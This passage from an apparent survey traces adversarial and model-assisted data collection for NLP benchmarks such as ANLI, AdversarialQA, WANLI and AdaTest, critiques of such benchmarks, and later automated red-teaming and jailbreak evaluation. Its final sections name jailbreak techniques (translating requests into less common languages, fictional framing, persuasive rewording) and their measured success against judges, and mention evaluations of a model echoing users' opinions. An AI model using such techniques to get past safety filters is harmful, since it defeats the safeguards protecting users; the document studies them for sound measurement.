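Xu and colleagues told some workers to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of using obvious profanity. After controlling for the workers' experience and the bot they talked to, they estimated that these instructions lowered the odds of an offensive message from the worker by about 30%. The odds of an offensive reply from the bot doubled when the workers judged the replies, but rose by only about 21% when later checkers did. As in Adversarial NLI, the writers counted more successes than other people confirmed.

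The conversations were useful for training a filter. The chatbot BlenderBot gave an acceptable reply in 55% of 180 stored adversarial conversations. The figure rose to 94.4% when a classifier trained on the new data screened both sides of the conversation. The test did not include live attacks on the filtered chatbot, so it does not show how well the filter would work against people who adapt to it.

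*TruthfulQA* (2021) used the model under attack to help choose its questions. It has 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat falsehoods that people commonly believe, including 100 in a category called "Misconceptions". The researchers wrote questions, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, and dropped most of those it answered correctly. That left 437 questions. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. The filtering cannot have made these 380 unusually hard for GPT-3 in particular, so they offer a check on its effect. People still wrote every question, so the filter made the set harder but did not reduce the amount of writing they had to do.

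### Synthetic questions and six model checkers

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used a model to multiply questions that people had already written. Their system worked on Wikipedia passages in three steps:

1. One model marks spans of the passage that could serve as answers.
2. BART, a network that generates text, writes a question for each answer. It has learned from the AdversarialQA questions and 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions.
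3. Six question answering models, which differ only in their random seeds, answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps the question. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. If no two agree, the program discards the question.

Models therefore wrote the questions and did the routine checking. In one comparison, all six models gave the intended answer to only 44% of about 567,000 generated questions. Replacing disputed answers let the program keep 93% of them. A model trained on this larger set scored 44.6 F1 on the questions written against RoBERTa, compared with 40.3 for one trained on the original 44%.

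The researchers also read 30 questions from each version of the generator. They found 28 valid when BART was trained on both kinds of question, but only 21 to 23 when it was trained on adversarial questions alone. The lower counts were mainly due to questions that did not match the intended answer.

The synthetic questions worked best as a supplement to human questions. On the RoBERTa set, a model trained only on synthetic questions scored 8.3 points lower than one trained on human questions. Adding 314,811 synthetic questions to the human ones raised the F1 score on that set from 53.1 to 58.0 and improved results on nine of the twelve datasets from the 2019 competition.

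The researchers then randomly assigned each worker to try to fool one of several models. An expert checked every apparent success. On average, workers fooled the model trained only on human questions 17.6% of the time and the model with added synthetic questions 8.8% of the time. Adding another 1.5 million synthetic questions made no difference on the stored adversarial tests, but workers fooled the resulting model more often, 12.3% of the time.

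Workers earned 20 cents per question and another 50 cents for each confirmed success. They fooled the model trained with cheap synthetic examples 8.8% of the time, so each confirmed error against it cost about $2.77 in pay, compared with about $1.64 for the model trained on human questions.

### Suggestions for human writers

Later that year, in *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues let the writers use the generator. A worker highlighted an answer in a passage and could ask for a suggested question, then use it, edit it or ignore it. In some settings, the program suggested the answer too. The adversary was the best question answering model on Dynabench at the time, an ELECTRA model trained on synthetic questions. Three other people checked each question, and the researchers collected 2,000 valid questions in each of 20 settings.

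In the last three of the table's five settings, the assistant was trained on AdversarialQA. "Hardest first" means workers saw the suggestions starting with those the adversary had answered worst, and "likeliest first" means they saw them starting with those with the highest probability under the generator.

| Setting | Median seconds per question | Verified model error rate | Median seconds per verified error |
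|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63% | 11,537 |
| Adversarial writing, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Questions suggested, hardest first | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| Questions and answers suggested, likeliest first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Questions and answers suggested, hardest first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

Bartolo and colleagues reported a 37.4% gain in speed and a fivefold gain in fooling rate, but in different settings. The fastest setting roughly tripled the fooling rate. The setting in the last row of the table still combined a fivefold gain with a 28% saving in time, and reduced the time per verified error from 81 minutes to 11. Suggesting only the question saved at most eight seconds per question, and only when the most likely suggestions came first. The other orders saved no time, perhaps because the harder suggestions took more effort to work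 with.

In a 2022 talk, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela argued that assistance brought the cost of adversarial collection down to that of ordinary collection. The time spent per question supports this if assisted adversarial writers are compared with ordinary writers who had no assistant. Ordinary writers with an assistant took as little as 37.5 seconds per question, and adversarial writers also earned bonuses.

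The workers asked the assistant for an average of 0.73 suggestions per question when they chose the answer themselves and 0.91 when the program proposed the answer. They therefore asked for no suggestions on at least 27% of questions in the first case and at least 9% in the second.

The effect on training was mixed. A model trained on questions from the fastest setting scored 40.3 F1 on the questions written against BERT, compared with 34.2 for a model trained on unassisted adversarial questions. On the competition datasets, however, it averaged 55.9, compared with 58.8 for the model trained on unassisted questions. Training on ordinary questions gave an average of only 52.0 on those datasets, although 98% of the unassisted adversarial questions had failed to fool the adversary. This fits the conclusion of Kaushik and colleagues that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding,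 though their larger training sets brought no such gain on outside datasets.

By April 2022, Thrush and colleagues described fooling a model and collaborating with generative models as the two usual ways to write examples on Dynabench.

### GPT-3 writes and workers review

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write the first draft of every example. They began with MultiNLI examples for which a RoBERTa model's confidence in the right label varied a great deal during training. They grouped each one with four similar examples that had the same label, and prompted GPT-3 to write another of the same kind.

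One MultiNLI example has the premise that a part has a 5% chance of being free of defects and the hypothesis that it has a 95% chance of having a defect. GPT-3 followed this pattern to generate the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied."

GPT-3 produced 372,404 pairs in the right format. Programs removed copies and other obvious failures, then kept the half for which RoBERTa's predictions were least stable. Two workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs, choosing a label and revising or discarding the text if needed. They discarded about 9% of the pairs and revised 3.54% of the remaining 107,885.

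That figure leaves out some of the workers' revisions, because a revision counted only if both workers on a pair had changed it. Liu and colleagues adopted this rule after finding that workers who could revise freely simplified the examples and brought back the old annotation artifacts.

Generating the text with GPT-3 cost $677.89. Reviewers earned 12 cents per pair, or about $28,500 in total for two reviews of each pair. The combined cost was about 27 cents per finished example, compared with the 64 cents that Kiela and colleagues reported for MultiNLI and about $1 for Adversarial NLI. Almost 98% of the money went to reviewers, so a cheaper generator would have saved very little.

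RoBERTa scored 89.3% on HANS after training on WANLI and 78.1% after training on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. On Adversarial NLI, the scores were 41.1% and 32.4%. Training on Adversarial NLI itself gave about 55%, so WANLI could not replace examples that people had written to fool a model. Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to fool a model, so WANLI has no fooling rate to compare.

WANLI also had faults. Only 15% of its examples are contradictions, although the three labels were equally common among the MultiNLI examples that GPT-3 started from. The United States accounts for 46% of its mentions of places, compared with 26% in MultiNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 41.6%, where a lower score is better. This was below the 49.6% for a MultiNLI sample of equal size but still above chance. When two reviewers chose different labels, a program picked one at random.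 Two of the researchers relabelled 80 such cases and agreed on only 49%, so many of these examples were probably ambiguous.

### How AdaTest searches for failures

WANLI's reviewers never saw the answers of the model that had guided the selection. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, combined machine writing with a live target. With CheckList's templates, a tester had to think of each kind of failure. In their system, AdaTest, GPT-3 proposes the tests and the tester judges them. As in CheckList, a test is an input with an expectation about the answer. The loop works as follows:

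1. The user chooses a topic, such as immigration, and supplies a few tests. The target model may pass all of them.
2. A program puts about seven tests from the topic into a prompt. It tends to place those that the target fails, or nearly fails, towards the end, where they influence GPT-3 most.
3. GPT-3 writes new tests, typically between 25 and 150.
4. The target model answers them all, and the program ranks them by how strongly the target fails.
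5. The user reads the top few, accepts the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics.
6. The accepted tests become material for the next prompt, and the loop starts again.

Repeating the process leads towards sentences that are both valid and difficult. One user started with "This is not good", which Microsoft's sentiment service gave a probability of 0 of being positive. That probability rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good" and to 0.94 for a later suggestion, "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

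The ranking keeps most of GPT-3's output from reaching a person. It also pushes faulty tests to the top, because a target model that answers correctly appears to fail when the test's expected answer is wrong. According to one suggested test, "I'm tired of being silenced" should not count as negative. A person has to reject such tests, for the same reason that Adversarial NLI needed checkers.

AdaTest also confirmed the earlier warning that passing CheckList's identity tests proves little. Ribeiro and Lundberg started from such tests and, after a single round of suggestions, found that Microsoft's service rated "I am a racial minority" as negative.

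Ten people with experience in language technology found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people, who had no technical training, looked for harmless political statements that Perspective would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface modelled on Dynabench. They always used the Dynabench-style interface first, so some of the gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimated that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which leaves at least a fourfold gain.

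Each of these testers judged validity alone. Six other people reviewed the political statements and approved those written on behalf of the opposite side about half as often as those written from the tester's own side. A fast tool does not help a tester know what another group would say. A later version, AdaTest++, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), lets the user mark a result as "Not sure".

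Users can also retrain the target model on the failures and test it again. Retesting matters because a repair can create a new shortcut. After training on neutral statements about immigration, one model began to rate "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral too, and another round of tests exposed the error. Ribeiro and Lundberg contrasted these quick repairs with Dynabench, where a round could take months.

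### The last human writers

Even with tools, people needed longer to find failures as models improved. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to write passages that would get past a classifier meant to block descriptions of injuries. Some contractors had a tool that showed which words influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. Before adversarial training, finding a failure took about 15 minutes with the tool and a little longer without it. Afterwards, both times roughly doubled.

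In February 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, in which a language model replaced people as the writer of test questions. A chatbot answered the questions, and a classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. Each additional question required only computing time, so the researchers could test far more questions than paid writers could have produced.

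People no longer wrote each example, explained the model's apparent error or checked the label, as they had in Adversarial NLI. They still decided what kind of failure to look for, wrote the attacking model's instructions and examined some of the results. The classifier had also learned what counts as offensive from people, through conversations that Xu and colleagues' workers had written and labelled.

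## How fair and how durable the adversarial benchmarks proved

ANLI and AdversarialQA began as records of where particular models failed on human-written examples. By the time language models began to replace the human writers, researchers were using both datasets as benchmarks to rank models. Critics doubted that examples one model got wrong could rank other models fairly. The benchmarks' creators hoped they would at least stay difficult for longer than ordinary tests.

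### Different errors in place of fewer

Bowman and Dahl argued against adversarial benchmarks in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, published in April 2021, the same month as Kiela and colleagues' full proposal for Dynabench. Bowman had helped create SNLI and MultiNLI. The two groups agreed that the standard benchmarks no longer measured progress, but Bowman and Dahl argued that collecting a model's failures was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful replacement. Their criticism applied both to writing examples against a live model and to filtering finished datasets.

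Critics mainly objected that a model can do well on an adversarial test by making different errors from the adversary's, without making fewer. Suppose 1,000 questions represent a task fairly and the adversary gets 100 of them wrong. The adversarial test keeps only those 100, so the adversary scores zero. A rival gets 150 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 20 of these are among the adversary's 100, so it scores 80% on the test. The rival is the worse model, but the test leaves out the other 130 questions it gets wrong.

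Bowman and Dahl suggested that researchers could even exploit this deliberately by pretraining a model on text that the adversary had never seen, so that the two would make different mistakes. ANLI's original results show a similar pattern, though not a deliberate one. XLNet beat RoBERTa on the two rounds written against RoBERTa, but RoBERTa beat XLNet on SNLI and MultiNLI, so the scores do not show which model was better at inference.

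Keeping only the examples that fool the adversary can also remove whole skills from a test. If the adversary already handles simple comparisons well, few of them will fool it and enter the test set. A later model that handles them badly then loses almost no points. Bowman and Dahl expected such selection to make datasets narrower. The randomised trial showed a similar pattern, with few questions about dates among those that fooled BERT.

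They proposed four criteria for a good benchmark:

- **Validity.** A clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The test must cover the full range of language that the task involves and contain few artifacts.
- **Reliable labels.** The test should exclude careless mistakes and handle examples on which people reasonably disagree. Bowman and Dahl's example was whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich".
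- **Statistical power.** The test must be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference that matters.
- **Disincentives for bias.** A model with harmful social biases should not score as well as an otherwise equal model without them.

The third criterion somewhat supports adversarial collection, because a harder test needs far fewer examples to detect a comparable improvement. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy takes a few thousand examples. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 new inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, while ANLI's 169,000 examples cost about $1 each.

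ANLI's test sets are still small by this standard. According to *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), the first two rounds have 1,000 test examples each and the third has 1,200. At an accuracy of 57%, a score on 1,200 examples has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. If researchers compare only two models' overall scores, a gap of less than about four points could plausibly be due to chance. Comparing the models' answers example by example can detect smaller differences.

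Bowman and Dahl wanted to repair ordinary data collection, and suggested having experts fill gaps in crowdsourced data and paying writers a bonus for avoiding overused words. They still saw a place for adversarial work in occasional competitions, where people try to fool each competing system and the organisers compare how hard it was. Because every system faces attacks designed for it, none gains an advantage by failing in unusual ways.

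### The answer from Dynabench

Kiela and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism when they proposed using a mix of adversaries and testing models on all past rounds as well as on good fixed test sets. They also noted that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models, so dependence on one adversary was "not necessarily a big problem yet".

Using several adversaries makes it harder for another model to score better simply because it differs from the adversary. Testing on all past rounds guards against a model losing abilities that earlier rounds tested, but not abilities that the first adversary already had, because no round tests them. Fixed test sets have to cover those abilities, and by accepting such sets, Kiela and colleagues accepted part of Bowman and Dahl's case.

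The two sides also held similar views on live contests. Dynabench originally measured how often people could fool a model, which becomes a competition of the kind Bowman and Dahl described if several models face the same writers. Bartolo and colleagues ran such a contest in their 2021 experiment with synthetic questions and found a difference between models that had not appeared in their stored tests. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about using the stored failures to rank models that had not been in the contest.

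### Filtering a test with eighteen adversaries

Testing these objections directly would be expensive, because it would require many datasets, each written against a different model. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used filtering as a cheaper substitute. Bowman was one of the researchers, so the study is not an independent check of his argument. They used each of 18 pretrained models in turn, ranging from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to remove the easy examples from four existing datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

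They used a version of the AFLite algorithm:

1. Train the adversary briefly on a small part of the training data. Use it to convert every example into a list of numbers that summarises the example.
2. Divide the training examples at random into two parts, and train a simple classifier on the summaries in one part. Use it to predict the labels of the other part and of all the test examples. Repeat this with many random divisions.
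3. Compute each example's predictability, which is the share of these predictions that are correct. If 100 classifiers label an example and 90 are right, its predictability is 0.9.
4. Remove every test example whose predictability reaches a set threshold. Remove the most predictable training examples too, up to a fixed number.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples, until too few training examples reach the threshold.

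The original algorithm filters the whole dataset before the split into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues kept the test examples out of the classifiers' training so that they could not influence the filter. In most cases, the first pass alone removed more than half of the test set.

They then trained all 18 models in the ordinary way and scored them on each filtered test. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa. Chance is about 33%. The effect was smaller on the two commonsense tests, where most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspected that the filter found fewer easy examples there because the models had not mastered those tasks.

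The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. On SNLI and MultiNLI, filtering with strong adversaries scrambled the ranking. On the commonsense tests, the stronger models still tended to score higher, but the exact order varied. This instability makes the ranking less useful for choosing between models, even though part of it is chance. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few examples can move a model several places.

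When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained network, the tested model almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and chance cannot explain these drops. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall and kept their places. The tested model was trained on the task separately from the adversary, so the shared weakness came from pretraining.

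Filtering also favoured disputed examples. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI test example, and the datasets' creators had kept those on which at least three agreed. These annotators agreed very strongly on the examples that AFLite removed in its first pass, whatever the adversary. They agreed less on the examples that survived, and less still when the adversary was stronger. The surviving examples might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. Using several adversaries together might reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but it would not solve this problem, because filtering with each of them favoured disputed examples.

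### Weaker evidence about ANLI itself

These results do not transfer directly to examples that people wrote. AFLite only selects from examples already in a dataset, and nobody rechecks the labels of those it keeps. ANLI's writers invented new examples, and other people checked the ones that went into its test sets.

Phang and colleagues tested the same 18 models on ANLI and AdversarialQA, without training them on adversarial data. About half scored no better than chance on ANLI's first round. On the second and third rounds, nearly all scored at chance, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa, the adversary in those rounds, scored well below chance. Almost all the models reached at least 20 F1 on AdversarialQA, and questions written against stronger adversaries were harder for every model.

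The pattern resembles the one from filtering, but only two of the 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, had served as adversaries in these datasets. Neither was among the strongest adversaries in the filtering experiment, and those were the ones that had distorted the rankings most. Phang and colleagues therefore drew no strong conclusion about live writing. They advised researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by its adversary's score. For ANLI, there is good evidence that RoBERTa's scores understate its ability, but much weaker evidence that the dataset misranks other models.

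### ANLI scores after 2020

On 3 July 2020, Meta (2020), then called Facebook, announced ANLI and claimed that its approach made the task "impossible to saturate". Like the later promise about Dynabench, this claim depended on researchers adding new rounds. The fourth round had reached only about 1,000 examples by 2021, and later studies have kept using the first three.

Scores on those three rounds have risen. Researchers trained the 2019 models on ANLI's training set, but later models mostly received the task in a prompt, with or without a few solved examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the 2026 figures, which are macro-F1. Macro-F1 should be close to accuracy when the three labels are about equally common. A dash marks a round without a separate figure here.

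| Model and year of the result | Training or prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 2019 | Trained on ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet, 2019 | Trained on ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Several solved examples | 36.8 | – | about 40 |
| Falcon-180B, 2023 | One solved example | 60.5 | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Several solved examples | – | – | below 70 |
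| Gemma 3 27B, 2026 | No solved examples | – | – | 60.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 2026 | 24 solved examples | – | – | 66.8 |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, which is chance, even with solved examples in the prompt. The largest version showed "signs of life" on round 3, closing almost half the gap between chance and the best published result. Kiela and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that models were still far from human performance. If the best published result was XLNet's 48.3%, GPT-3 scored about 40%, which is above chance by only about 7 points, so both descriptions are fair.

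Three and a half years later, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reported scores for Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters. Given one solved example, it beat every 2019 result on rounds 2 and 3 but scored below RoBERTa and XLNet on round 1. Its scores also varied less between rounds. RoBERTa scored 29 points lower on round 3 than on round 1, XLNet 19 points lower, and Falcon only about 4 points lower. Much of the apparent rise in difficulty from round to round therefore depended on the kind of model and how it was trained.

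Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report*, first published in April 2024, gives one ANLI score per model without separating the rounds. Given seven solved examples, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Phi-3-small both scored 58.1%, and the larger Phi-3-medium scored 55.8%. A later table for the Phi-3.5 models omits ANLI.

By November 2024, release papers for large language models rarely included a test of natural language inference. Madaan and colleagues wrote that month that only GPT-3's had, though the Falcon and Phi-3 reports did too. They tested six open models that had been pretrained but not further trained as assistants. On round 3, these models did poorly without solved examples. One example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, stayed below 70%, and the test still separated large models from small ones.

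The most recent scores in the table are from the November 2026 study by Perez and colleagues of how best to choose solved examples for a prompt. Without examples, the three larger models, from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, scored between 60.0 and 61.5 on round 3, and the three smaller ones between 45.5 and 47.0. The best choice of examples added between 2.4 and 6.8 points. These gains probably overstate the benefit slightly, because each is the best of several prompt designs. All six scores without examples are multiples of 0.5, which is typical of accuracies measured on 200 test items. If so, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

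These models have at most about 30 billion parameters and are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Their scores show that ANLI is still difficult for small and mid-sized open models, but not whether the strongest models have mastered it.

### AdversarialQA scores after 2020

Perez and colleagues ran the same experiment on the questions from *Beat the AI*. Without solved examples, the six models scored between 38.4 and 56.4 F1. With about 50 short examples in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B reached 68.5 and Qwen 3 30B reached 67.9. Phi-4 rose from 42.4 to 66.0. A gain that large probably comes partly from learning the expected form of an answer, since every extra word lowers the F1 score.

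A single human reader averaged about 76 on the three original test sets, with scores from 73.7 to 78.5. The RoBERTa model that Bartolo and colleagues trained on SQuAD and the questions written against RoBERTa averaged about 61. If Perez and colleagues' sample mixed the three sets evenly, a mid-sized model with no special training had halved the gap between that model and the human reader by 2026. By this measure, AdversarialQA appears closer to saturation than ANLI. But one reader's score is not the highest possible, because people often disagree about where an answer begins and ends.

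### Disputed labels and the real ceiling

A model that scores 67% on ANLI has 33 points left to gain only if every label is right. The best evidence about annotator disagreement in inference data comes from ChaosNLI, a collection that two of ANLI's creators, Yixin Nie and Mohit Bansal, built with Xiang Zhou in 2020. It has 100 new labels for each of more than 4,500 examples. About a third of the examples come from SNLI, a third from MultiNLI, and a third from αNLI, where the task is to choose the more plausible explanation for two events.

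Madaan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labeled each example, to study the remaining errors of large models. The majority's label differed from the original in 32% of the MultiNLI examples, 25% of the SNLI examples and 11% of the αNLI examples. A system that always gave the majority's answer would score only 68% on the MultiNLI examples by the original labels. These examples are harder than average, so the 68% doesn't apply to MultiNLI as a whole.

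In one example, the premise was "Sorry but that's how it is." and the hypothesis was that this is how things are and that there are "no apologies about it". Of the 100 people who labeled the pair, 48 chose entailment, 40 contradiction and 12 neutral. Llama 3.1 405B chose contradiction, which is also MultiNLI's label, so its answer counts as correct even though more people chose entailment.

When Madaan and colleagues replaced the original labels with majority labels, Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 69.7% on the MultiNLI examples and from 64.6% to 67.3% on the SNLI examples. The model did better on examples where people agreed. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of its errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one, so many of the remaining errors on that benchmark may be weak evidence about the model's ability.

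ChaosNLI does not cover ANLI, so any figure for ANLI's ceiling is a rough estimate. Bowman and Dahl cited earlier work that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several inference datasets. If the same share of ANLI is ambiguous, and an ideal reader matches the recorded label on half of those examples, that reader would score 90%. If ANLI's labels are as disputed as those in ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI samples, the ceiling would be 75% or 68%, respectively.

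ANLI's checks favour the higher estimate, since at least two other people agreed with the label of every test example. But these checks stop plain mistakes much better than they stop disputed labels. Let p be the share of all people who would agree with the writer. The label passes if the first two checkers both agree, or if one of them agrees and so does the third:

chance of passing = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p

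If only 5% of people would agree with the writer, the label passes less than 1% of the time. If 40% would agree, it passes about 35% of the time, and the model may then be recorded as wrong even though it gave the more popular answer. Writers looking for a model's errors are more likely to find these cases than writers with no model to fool. The story of Greg's survey was probably one of them, since its "correct" label depends on whether "some" rules out "all".

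*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives further reason for caution. It examined datasets from TRUE, a collection for checking whether one text is consistent with another. Experts reviewed examples on which language models disagreed with the recorded label, and the study found a considerable number of wrong labels in every dataset. ANLI was not one of these datasets, but its test sets consist entirely of examples on which a model disagreed with the label.

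A ceiling between 70% and 90% is therefore plausible. Llama 3.1 405B had nearly saturated round 3 by 2024 if the ceiling is 70%, but was still about 20 points short if it is 90%. Collecting 100 labels for each of ANLI's test examples, as in ChaosNLI, would largely settle the question.

### Three kinds of ageing

A benchmark can lose its value because models get better at the task, the test leaks into their training data, or researchers stop using it. These problems have affected ANLI to very different degrees.

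Stronger models have eroded ANLI's difficulty, but slowly. GLUE stayed difficult for little more than a year and SuperGLUE for about twenty months, while ANLI's third round still separated large models from small ones more than four years after its release. HellaSwag appeared in the same year as ANLI, and the best model in the paper that introduced it scored 47.3%, close to XLNet's 48.3% on ANLI's third round. In 2023 Falcon-180B scored 89.0% on HellaSwag and 56.8% on that round. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to live human writing, and disputed labels may be holding ANLI's scores down. Still, Kiela and colleagues' bet that a more expensive dataset would stay difficult for longer looks reasonable.

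There is little evidence that leaked test data has raised ANLI scores. Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they could search the training data. They looked for runs of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also occurred in the test examples, then compared scores on the full test with scores on the examples that had little overlap. Almost every ANLI example shared at least one run with the training data, probably because its premises came from public texts. But overlap with a premise does not reveal the label, and they found practically no inflation of scores. They examined only one collection of training data, and other developers may have trained their models on different copies of the test, or on ANLI's public training set, from which a model would learn the regular writers' habits even if no test data leaked.

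The loss of interest is easier to document. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, found few natural language inference results for modern language models, which they attributed to a shift towards general tests such as MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects. Their study tested five small open models on MultiNLI and two other datasets, but not on ANLI. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 table still includes HellaSwag, on which scores were already much higher.

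Researchers still use ANLI for other purposes. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes ANLI's second round among the tests for a new training technique, and Perez and colleagues used the third to study prompts. A fixed set of moderately difficult examples was enough for both studies.

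## Which lessons automated test generation kept and which it dropped

By the end of 2022, one language model could write test inputs by the thousand and another could grade the replies. Researchers who had paid people to do this work had learned six lessons from it:

- Confirm that an apparent failure is a real one.
- Report the attempts and the cost behind each confirmed failure.
- Use several target models.
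- Work in rounds, and keep the old tests.
- Plan which abilities to cover, as well as hunting for failures.
- Test ordinary inputs alongside adversarial ones.

Later groups followed some of this advice, though not always because they had read it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) cites both Dynabench and Adversarial NLI, so the influence is documented. Others arrived at similar practices from measurement theory or from complaints on social media, so their work only resembles the earlier advice.

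### Machine-written questions and human samples

Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write attacks in February 2022, and that December they used models to write whole evaluations. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* describes 154 datasets, which test behaviors such as repeating a user's opinions back to them. People still checked the data. Crowd workers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, depending on the dataset.

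Even at the lower figure, wrong labels did less harm here than in an adversarial dataset. The team did not select questions based on whether a target model got them wrong, so there was no particular reason for wrong labels to accumulate in the final set. In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), by contrast, checkers failed to confirm about half of the model's apparent errors.

*BenchBench* (2026) describes a larger system, in which models design benchmarks for other models. The designer models wrote 16,669 distinct items, and 14,893 remained after filtering. Two people then read a sample of 150 items, 25 from each of six designer models. Both raters finished 146 items, and at least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of those, or 3.4%.

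The raters agreed on 97.3% of the items, mostly because flaws were rare. They disagreed on four items, and agreed on only one of the five that at least one of them judged fatally flawed. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.32. The share of fatally flawed items is therefore 0.7% if both raters must object and 3.4% if one objection is enough. At the higher rate, about 500 faulty items would remain in the filtered set, but this estimate is rough because the sample was not a simple random draw.

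BenchBench thus kept the human check but applied it to about 1% of the items. ANLI's checkers had read every test example.

### What a judge counts as a failure

Checking a model's answer is harder when it is free text, because there is no reference answer to compare it with. This is a particular problem in research on jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge, usually a program, decides that the attack worked.

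Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, and compared three judges. A keyword matcher counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences between answers scored the replies. The third judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, assessed whether each reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the three target models.

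| Attack | Keyword matcher | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Setting the request in a fictional scene | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Rewording the request persuasively | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked best of the eight attacks under two judges and worst under the third. The researchers read 50 replies from one target, Vicuna, selected by the classifier's scoring procedure, and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. The keyword matcher counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it gives no harmful help.

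The Qwen3 judge found many successes among the fictional scenes, where the classifier found none, so it is not simply the strictest judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the individual replies, so they could not calculate any judge's error rate. Their results show that the choice of judge can change a success rate by a factor of 36, but the true rate for translation may not be 2.7%.

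A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how with a short formula. Let a be the true success rate of an attack, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

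In their example, an attack really works half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on one system and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the other:

- 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so reporting it would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error separately for each target model and attack. They also cite a real case in which two judges often misclassified one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that error with other models.

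Sometimes a test wrongly counts an answer as a failure because the request broke no rule. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from companies' usage policies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which does not seem to violate a policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten political prompts and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that plainly broke no rule. A model that answered those two had not failed, even if the judge was right that it had complied.

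### One attempt or 392

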